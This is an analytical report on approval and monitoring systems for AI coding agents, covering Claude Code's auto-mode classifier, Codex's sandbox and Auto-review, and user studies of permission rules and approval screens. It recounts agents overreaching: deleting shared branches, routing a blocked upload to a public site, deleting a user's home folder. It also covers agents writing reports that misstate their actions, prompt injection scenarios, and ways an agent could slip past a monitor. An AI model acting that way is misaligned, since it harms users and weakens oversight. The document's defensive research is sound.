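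Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off, but recommended using it in isolated environments. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, and a project's own settings file can't switch on auto mode or bypass mode. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, so many of the people who rely on it will not have chosen it.

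### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes three steps. The harness takes each tool call through them in order and stops at the first one that applies.

1. **Safe tools and saved rules.** Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow allow rule, such as one for a code formatter. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as `Bash(python:*)`, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the remaining steps.
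2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can create and change files in the project folder without any review. Anthropic's reasoning is that routine coding shouldn't have to wait, and that users can inspect these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files.
3. **The classifier.** Everything else goes to a model that allows or blocks it. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services and changes to files outside the project.

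The classifier applies a written policy with more than twenty rules for blocking actions. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code, and interfering with other people's work. A few exceptions allow routine actions that would otherwise match a rule, such as installing a package the project already lists. Users can edit the rules and exceptions and name the servers and services they trust. By default, only the project's own repository counts as trusted.

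The policy also defines user authorisation strictly. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), and the agent tried to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

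The classifier can sometimes judge a command better than a person reading a prompt. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's contents are in the earlier tool call, so the classifier can check them. A user asked to approve `python3 setup.py` sees only the command. This advantage disappears if the script was already in the project, because the agent then reads it as tool output, which the classifier never receives.

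### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations

Before the session reaches the classifier, the harness removes everything except the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that it can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent trying to delete a database might write that the user approved this earlier, or that the database is only a test copy. Such claims could mislead the classifier even if they were honest mistakes.

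Tool output poses a different problem because a web page or file may contain instructions from an attacker, which is known as prompt injection. If an agent follows such an instruction and tries to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can detect that the user never asked for this, even without identifying the source of the instruction. A separate check scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack.

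Anthropic also tested showing the classifier other inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool output made it worse at catching overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier blocked actions users had plainly requested because it couldn't read the requests.

Withholding the output makes some actions harder to judge. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against injected instructions.

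### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check runs only occasionally.

Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overreach and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

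| | False alarms, real tool calls | Misses, real overreach | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. If Anthropic had instead asked the user about everything the first stage flagged, 10,000 harmless calls would have produced about 850 prompts. With both stages, they produce about 40 blocks, most of which never reach a person.

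The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false-alarm rate. It represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier might also be more likely to miss.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, one user told the agent to "Clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. These errors are hard to remove because how much a user meant to allow with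 a vague request may depend on things they never wrote down.

### What happens after a block

When the model blocks an action, the harness doesn't normally ask the user about it. It returns the refusal to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt, and the user may never know about it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a different arrangement, which an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. That design asks people far more often, but it lets them decide before the agent starts looking for alternatives.

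When an agent's first plan fails, the alternatives it tries can be worse. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do.

If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, so the agent can't keep trying indefinitely. If there is no screen for asking the user, the harness ends the session.

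An agent that gets three attempts before the user is asked may still get a harmful action past the classifier. Suppose it tries three ways to reach the same harmful result, and the classifier independently misses each one 17% of the time. The chance that all three are blocked is 0.83³, or about 57%, so the agent would succeed 43% of the time before the user was asked. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that recognises one version is more likely to recognise the next, and most agents aren't so persistent. But the limit on repeated blocks is meant for agents that are stuck or misbehaving, and it doesn't help when the classifier allows a single dangerous action.

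In auto mode, there are also some actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. By default, these include sending private code or passwords to an outside service, and organisations can add their own rules. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

This resembles a hospital's near-hard stop, with an exception that takes only a keystroke. However, the classifier still has to recognise that an action is forbidden, so the rule is less reliable than a deny rule in code. Leaving auto mode also restores the user's broad allow rules, so someone who switches modes for one upload and forgets to switch back could let the agent run any Python command without a check.

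Denials alone don't show that the classifier is stopping harmful actions. About 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a denial, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is working. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Gusto's denials could be mostly correct or all mistakes, and someone would have to check what the agent was trying to do to find out.

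### Anthropic's later evidence

In the August 2026 experiment, testers caught 13.6% of the 1,053 planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. This is the most direct comparison available between a model and people, although Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either on that task. The result also doesn't show that the classifier had improved since March, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many of the 52 earlier cases depended on what the user had meant.

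#### Attacks by Apollo Research

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information. For example, the classifier can now check whether a repository is public before the agent sends code to it, and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

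Apollo then tested the new version of the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the previous version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the previous version had caught. Across all the attacks, old and new, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The results on the unseen attacks are more convincing, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the others. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the changes Anthropic describes would bring it to just under 8%, still a clear improvement. But a classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more actions overall, and Anthropic doesn't say how the false alarm rate changed. These rates also don't predict misses in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

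#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was, with deleting rows from a live database scoring 7, and from 0 to 10 on how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm scoring 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

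This comparison is observational. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may have differed from other users in skill or in the work they did. Anthropic had also advised people to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure by hand. If users followed that advice, more of the manual sessions would have involved live databases and other systems where a mistake scores 7 or more. Manual sessions could then look worse even if auto mode prevented no harm.

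The figures also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer, serious harm would occur in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto-mode sessions per 10,000, reversing the result. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. A trial that randomly assigned users to a mode and counted harm in all their sessions would avoid both problems.

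#### Prompt injection

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But in bypass mode, which has no classifier, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted almost all of these attacks by themselves, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials later that August, so the zero success rate applies only to the attacks Trajectory Labs tested.

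### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on the kind of request that Anthropic had found hardest, using 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the limits weren't. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tasks were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing leftover build files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how much a mistake would affect and how risky the action was.

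Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. A Claude Opus model labelled each one as authorised or not, and people checked its labels. The published counts and percentages together give this breakdown:

| | Overreach | Authorised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Classifier allowed it | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| Never reached the classifier | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

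Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 cases of overreach, or 81%. In 51 of them, the classifier could not block the change because the agent made it by editing a file inside the project. This happened most when the task was to remove leftover files. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the overreach.

Even among the actions it did review, the classifier blocked 30% of the overreaching ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these prompts it separated the two no better than chance.

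Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. More than half of the actions in their test were overreach, which would be extraordinary in normal work. The labels are also debatable, because when a request is ambiguous enough, a careful person might disagree with the researchers about whether the user had authorised an action. The test dates from April, before Apollo's attacks led Anthropic to strengthen the classifier.

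The gap for project files is harder to explain away because it comes from the design of auto mode, not the difficulty of the prompts. It was still there in version 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used in a comparison of several automated approvers. Version control lets a user undo a bad edit to source code, but only if they notice it and had saved the earlier version. It doesn't restore a service that another program shut down after reading the edited file. Anthropic could have the classifier check edits to files that control live systems, but it would first have to identify those files.

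### Codex's sandbox and Auto-review

Codex relies more on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs with network access off by default, and that the operating system usually confines it to the folder the user is working in. The agent can edit files and run ordinary commands there without asking. The operating system blocks any command that would break these limits, so the boundary doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

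Under the usual policy, called "on-request", Codex sends a request to a reviewer when the agent needs to cross the boundary. The reviewer is the user by default, but the user can choose Auto-review instead. OpenAI's *Permission modes* recommends starting with manual requests for most tasks, and people who want Auto-review in the desktop app have to enable it in the settings first. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a configuration used within the company that requires the sandbox, turns Auto-review on and restricts which internet addresses the agent can reach.

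Auto-review is a second Codex agent whose only job is to decide on these requests. It sees more than Claude's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks before deciding, so it may be able to find out whether "job abc123" belongs to the user. However, the agent's explanations and any malicious text in the tool output can also influence its decision. No published test compares the two approaches on the same actions with everything else held equal.

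A denied request goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Users can overrule a denial, but their approval covers only one retry of that exact action. Auto-review still checks the retry and can refuse it if its policy doesn't let users make that exception. Overruling a denial is a narrower exception than switching off auto mode because it doesn't loosen the checks on any other action.

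#### How many prompts remain

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went outside it, and Auto-review approved 713 of them.
- Auto-review denied the other 7. In 4 cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped and asked the user.

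With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. OpenAI puts the overall reduction at roughly 200-fold. It calls the snapshot illustrative because the numbers depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

Most of the reduction in prompts probably comes from the sandbox, before a model reviews anything. Anthropic's sandbox cut prompts by 84%, as described earlier. OpenAI's snapshot has no comparable figure. It shows that 92.8% of actions stayed inside the boundary, but many of those, such as reading a file, might not have caused a prompt even without a sandbox.

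OpenAI advises users who still get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder the agent regularly needs. That seems sensible, because actions inside a well-chosen boundary run without review, so neither a person nor a model can misjudge them.

#### How well Auto-review catches danger

Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injection cases involving malicious code, stolen secrets or uploads to outside services. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83% for real overreach, because each company wrote or collected its own examples.

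OpenAI measured false alarms by testing Auto-review on requests that users had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This measure is less reliable if some users clicked "approve" without reading. A few of the 0.9% that Auto-review denied may have been dangerous, and some of the 99.1% may have been requests that both the user and the model were wrong to approve.

There is some evidence from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had looked into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said this happened most often when people had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. A handful of reports can't show how much safer the other modes are, but a sandbox limited to the project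 folder would normally prevent this accident.

An agent can still damage files inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. Trębacz and colleagues also found that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

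### Control, shared mistakes and lost practice

Michael and Roesner's complaint that users have little control over a model reviewer applies only partly to these two products. Claude Code users can edit the classifier's rules, and OpenAI publishes Auto-review's policy and lets users replace it, although an employer's settings take precedence.

Some users change the rules. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't want Claude to speak for him. But a model still has to interpret the edited policy, and users can't easily check how the model will apply it to a new command. For actions that must never happen, a deny rule in code is safer. Engineers at Nuro use such rules to block recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it.

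A reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the agent. When auto mode launched, its classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models that users could run as the agent. If both models take "clean up" to include deleting shared branches, the second check adds nothing. A separate reviewer may still catch mistakes caused by pressure to finish a task. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent under this pressure may treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

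Using a different company's model as the reviewer might make shared mistakes less common. *Shall We Approve?* shows that this setup is possible by running auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier.

People don't necessarily catch what a model misses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. If the testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers, or reviewers who knew the project, might have caught more.

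The third concern is that people who rarely review commands may get worse at it. None of these studies measured this, but it's plausible because someone who sees 3 requests instead of 720 gets much less practice, and those 3 are likely to be difficult. They may also arrive hours into a session that the user hasn't been following. One Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and left it working until 5 a.m. If the agent had asked him something at midnight, he would have had to work out what it was doing before he could answer well, or the agent would have had to wait until morning.

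Clicking "allow" hundreds of times isn't useful practice if people don't read the prompts. A few requests that deserve attention may keep someone more alert than many routine ones, if that person has the time and information to judge them.

Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand, and some already divide their work this way. A cloud engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each tool call himself. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own code, but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Both also get regular practice on decisions that matter. However, this approach relies on users recognising high-stakes work before they start, and an agent can make a routine task risky by trying to access a production database halfway through. The user then has to depend on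 the classifier or on a rule they wrote in advance.

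## Permission rules written in advance

Users can settle some decisions before an agent starts work by writing rules about the consequences of its actions. For each type of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, the user chooses whether the agent may act, must ask first or must never act. Code outside the model applies that choice to every tool call. The Claude chatbot offers a similar choice for individual tools, with settings that Michael and Roesner list as "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". A rule about deletion covers more than a setting for one tool, because it applies to emails, files and calendar entries, including those handled by tools the user connects later.

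Alert fatigue doesn't affect decisions that a rule has already settled. A user who chooses "never" for deletion blocks the hundredth attempt as reliably as the first. An "allow" rule is just as permanent, which may be a problem for users who set broad allow rules in Claude Code.

### Matching tools to consequences

To apply a rule about deletion, code needs a record of which tools delete things. In Yan's proxy, a model labels each tool from its name, description and list of inputs when the agent first discovers it. The proxy stores the labels and looks them up at each call. Labels are assigned without the arguments of any particular call, so a tool that runs shell commands gets the same label whether the agent uses it to list a folder or erase one.

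Yan compared the model's labels with those of three human annotators on 100 tools not used to refine its instructions. The main label matched for 90% of tools and the full set of action labels for 69%. Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model had low confidence cut the misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

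The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on ordinary tools may be lower. Yan still concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. For a fixed set of tools, people could check the labels by hand, as Yan did for the experiment below.

### An experiment with 113 people

In August 2026, Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. It sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of its 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach:

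- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five of the necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

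| | Approval of every action | Model screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions but only 5.9% of the necessary ones, so they could tell the two apart fairly well.

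The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimates that this group blocked 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

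Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was smaller. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members and may have differed from the rest. However, the gap between rules and approval of every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the people assigned at random. Only 16 of them wrote rules, so that estimate is less precise.

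Yan is the study's only author and chose which actions counted as overreach. Yan registered the main analyses before collecting the data, which left less room to pick favourable ones afterwards, but another researcher might have scripted the day differently. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might be glad of the insurance. At least 84% of people in each group approved the call to the airport. Excluding that call, people with rules still approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% of it under model screening and 32% among people asked to approve every action.

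### Preferring to be asked

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves the decision for later, so 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of these prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

Yan distinguishes between preferring to be asked and committing to a rule that settles future decisions. Before the simulated day, participants had said what the assistant should do in two examples from each category. In 22 cases, a participant answered "do it automatically" to both examples or "never" to both, but participants set the matching rule in only 11 of these cases, so even those with a clear and consistent preference often kept the decision open.

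Participants later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that matched an example they had answered "never" to. Seeing the details may have changed their minds, or they may have found it easier to agree to a specific request than to a general one.

Keeping the decision open was reasonable for some categories. The spending rule covered a $35 airport ride that the user had requested, but also insurance and a lounge pass that the user didn't want. "Never" would have blocked the ride, and "allow" would have permitted all three purchases. A spending limit wouldn't have helped, because the ride cost more than either of the unwanted purchases. The rule would have needed to name the purpose or the seller.

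An attacker can get around a limit on individual purchases by splitting a payment into small pieces. In a simulation from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this attack always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when it had one. A rule allowing purchases under $30, for example, needs a daily or weekly limit too.

The private information category was different because the user's tasks never required it, so "never" would have blocked both overreach actions without blocking anything useful. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and two chose "allow", and together they let 36 of the category's 70 actions go ahead. If everyone had chosen "never" for this category and behaved the same otherwise, the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach instead of 40%, about as much as the group with model screening. However, participants didn't know what the day's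 tasks would be, and on another day they might have wanted the assistant to check their bank balance.

#### Why the rules group approved more

Participants with rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the prompts went to people who were more willing to approve, and the comparison doesn't show that rules caused the higher rate.

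That can't explain the whole gap, though. Even if the group had refused all 46 overreach actions that their rules settled automatically, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, so that a prompt seemed like a sign of a well-behaved assistant. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so this is a guess. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so users of a design like this might not notice that it protects them less.

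### Fewer prompts did not lead to more refusals

Fewer, more relevant prompts showed no sign of improving people's decisions in the cleanest test in Yan's data, though they should if prompts wear people out. The test compares the group with model screening to the group asked to approve every action, because both saw all seven overreach actions. The group with screening answered 10 prompts instead of 18, and 70% of its prompts were about overreach instead of 39%. It refused 53.9% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

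This result is evidence against the idea that cutting prompts improves each decision right away. It provides little evidence about fatigue, because the whole study took about 11 minutes and no one saw more than 18 prompts, so nobody had time to get tired. The app store experiment, by contrast, followed people for three weeks and roughly 70 warnings each.

Yan's participants also had good reasons to stay alert, since they had instructions to supervise the assistant as they would a new one, and more than a third of its actions were overreach. People who approved every action spent an average of 8 seconds on each prompt, which is more than enough time to read a line such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". A developer who has seen 500 harmless requests that week may spend much less time on each one.

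Researchers could test long-run fatigue by having people use the same agent for several weeks and randomly assigning them to see many or few harmless prompts. Both groups would face the same planted attempts by the agent to overreach, and the researchers would compare what share each group catches at the end. If fatigue matters, the group with fewer prompts should catch more, even if both groups were equally good at catching overreach at the start.

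No such trial exists yet, but *Approve What, Exactly?* simulates sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. The best approval policy depended on how quickly the simulated user was assumed to tire. Fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

The rules in Yan's experiment sometimes removed the wrong prompts. Each "allow" rule for spending stopped the assistant from asking about the insurance and the lounge pass as well as the ride. The rules took about 31 seconds to set up, and the estimated overall saving of 13 seconds could easily be due to chance. Over months of use, the set-up time would matter much less.

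### Approvals that apply only within limits

Users may find it easier to commit to a rule when they have a real request in front of them and can see exactly what the rule would cover. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built Conleash to offer such rules. It sits between an agent and its tools and describes each tool call in four ways:

- where the data comes from, such as one file, its folder or anywhere on the computer
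- where the data goes, such as the agent's own context, an internal network or the public internet
- whether the data is sensitive
- what the call does, such as read, write, delete or run a program

When the user approves a call, Conleash offers to save the approval in several versions, some broader than others. A later call runs without a prompt only if it falls within a saved approval on all four points. Suppose the agent asks to search a folder of sales documents and the user allows reading anywhere in that folder. The agent can then search other files there without asking. It has to ask again before searching the user's home folder, because the location is broader, or before deleting a sales document, because the action is different.

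Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", and no later approval can override them. Conleash tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, so an agent can't get around this prohibition by compressing a private file and emailing the archive.

A model translates each call into the four descriptions, and ordinary code compares them with the saved approvals. This makes the final decision predictable, but a mistranslation can still make it wrong, as with Yan's labels. In tests, the translation took 4.7 seconds per call, while the comparison took 8 milliseconds. Li and colleagues say that preparing and storing translations in advance could remove most of the delay.

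#### What 16 users did

Li and colleagues had 16 people try Conleash and a standard prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for a whole tool. Each person completed three tasks with each system, answering permission requests from recorded agent sessions. In four of the six tasks, the agent eventually did more than it was asked to, for instance by emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

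Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% with the standard prompt. People were therefore much more willing to save an approval when it had limits, which supports Yan's suggestion that narrower rules would make it easier to decide in advance, although the two studies involved different people and tasks. Conleash also let 41.9% of tool calls run without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them.

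In three further tasks with a live agent, participants wrote their own prohibitions, and Conleash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. It couldn't interpret the other three, which included "don't touch my photos". Someone who writes a vague prohibition needs to know that it isn't working, or they may rely on protection they don't have.

Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred Conleash, and the other had no preference. One of the researchers moderated every session by video call, which may have encouraged favourable answers and careful behaviour. Before the study, 13 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, yet during it they rarely chose that option with the standard prompt.

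Li and colleagues also don't report the result that matters most for safety, which is how often participants refused when the agent crossed a limit and Conleash asked them about it. Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, so asking at the right moment may not be enough.

#### How many prompts remain

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They counted 291 calls that went beyond what the user had already approved. Conleash detected 278 of these, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. Auto mode checks whether an action is risky in itself, and many of these calls may have been harmless, such as writes to a second project that the developer also wanted to change. The 285 calls it didn't stop were therefore not necessarily dangerous.

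If each detected crossing had triggered a prompt, the developers would have seen at least one prompt for every five tool calls. That is far fewer than if they had to approve every call, but a long session could still produce dozens of prompts, many of them for harmless calls.

A system could ask less often by predicting what the user would say. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used the choices of 205 people to train an assistant that decides whether an agent may share a user's data. The assistant predicted 66.9% of decisions correctly without data on a person's earlier choices. Adding their choices from one to four earlier requests improved this by 10.8%, but roughly a quarter of its predictions were still wrong. Yan proposes a safer compromise in which the system detects a pattern, such as repeated approvals of messages to one colleague, and suggests a rule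 for that colleague that the user has to confirm.

Users also need a way to withdraw rules they no longer want. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. They found no way in Claude Cowork to withdraw an agent's access to a folder within a session, and old sessions kept their access when a user reopened them. Conleash doesn't yet let users put a time limit on an approval, such as "allow for today".

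## What the approval screen shows

Rules and filters still leave some requests for a person to decide. Most approval prompts show only the agent's next step. If the danger comes from something the agent did earlier, even a careful reviewer can't see it in the prompt.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains an attacker's instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Nothing in the request gives the reviewer a reason to refuse, but approving it sends the auditor the data the user wanted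 to hold back.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because the reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Tying each approval to one exact action doesn't prevent cumulative violations, since the reviewer in this example approves exactly what the agent then does.

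### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that connects a request to the events behind it. For the invoice request, it shows:

- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact tool, file and recipient
- the combined consequence, which is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor
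- the recorded events that support this statement, which the reviewer can open and check

The screen doesn't say whether the action breaks the restriction. The reviewer has to compare the two and decide.

A separate program records the agent's tool calls and their effects. Like Conleash, it tracks data from one call to the next, and it gives each new file the history of everything the agent used to make it. This is deliberately cautious, so a file can inherit the history of data it doesn't contain. A harmless file of totals also comes from the invoice rows, so the program has to consider how the agent made the file as well as what went into it.

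The agent's own description of its work would be a poor substitute for these records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The true share may be lower, because a language model did about half of the matching between reports and logs, and it counted actions as reported more often than a human reader did.

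A good summary leaves out routine steps, but a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell whether the missing steps were routine. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further agents strayed from their stated plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan instead of what they had actually done. A user who had approved the plan could find such a report reassuring when they had the most reason to check the work closely.

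### Comparing four screens

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions.

The first screen was an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's restriction and a full log of events in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the third screen but organised them around the consequence.

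| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the ledger approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people with the ordinary prompt, but they also refused more legitimate ones. The measures used for the radiologists can separate better judgment from a greater readiness to refuse, and both contributed to the drop. Sensitivity rose from about 1.26 with the ordinary prompt to 1.77 with the ledger, meaning that people with the ledger were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. The criterion fell from 0.75 to 0.19, meaning that they also needed less evidence to refuse.

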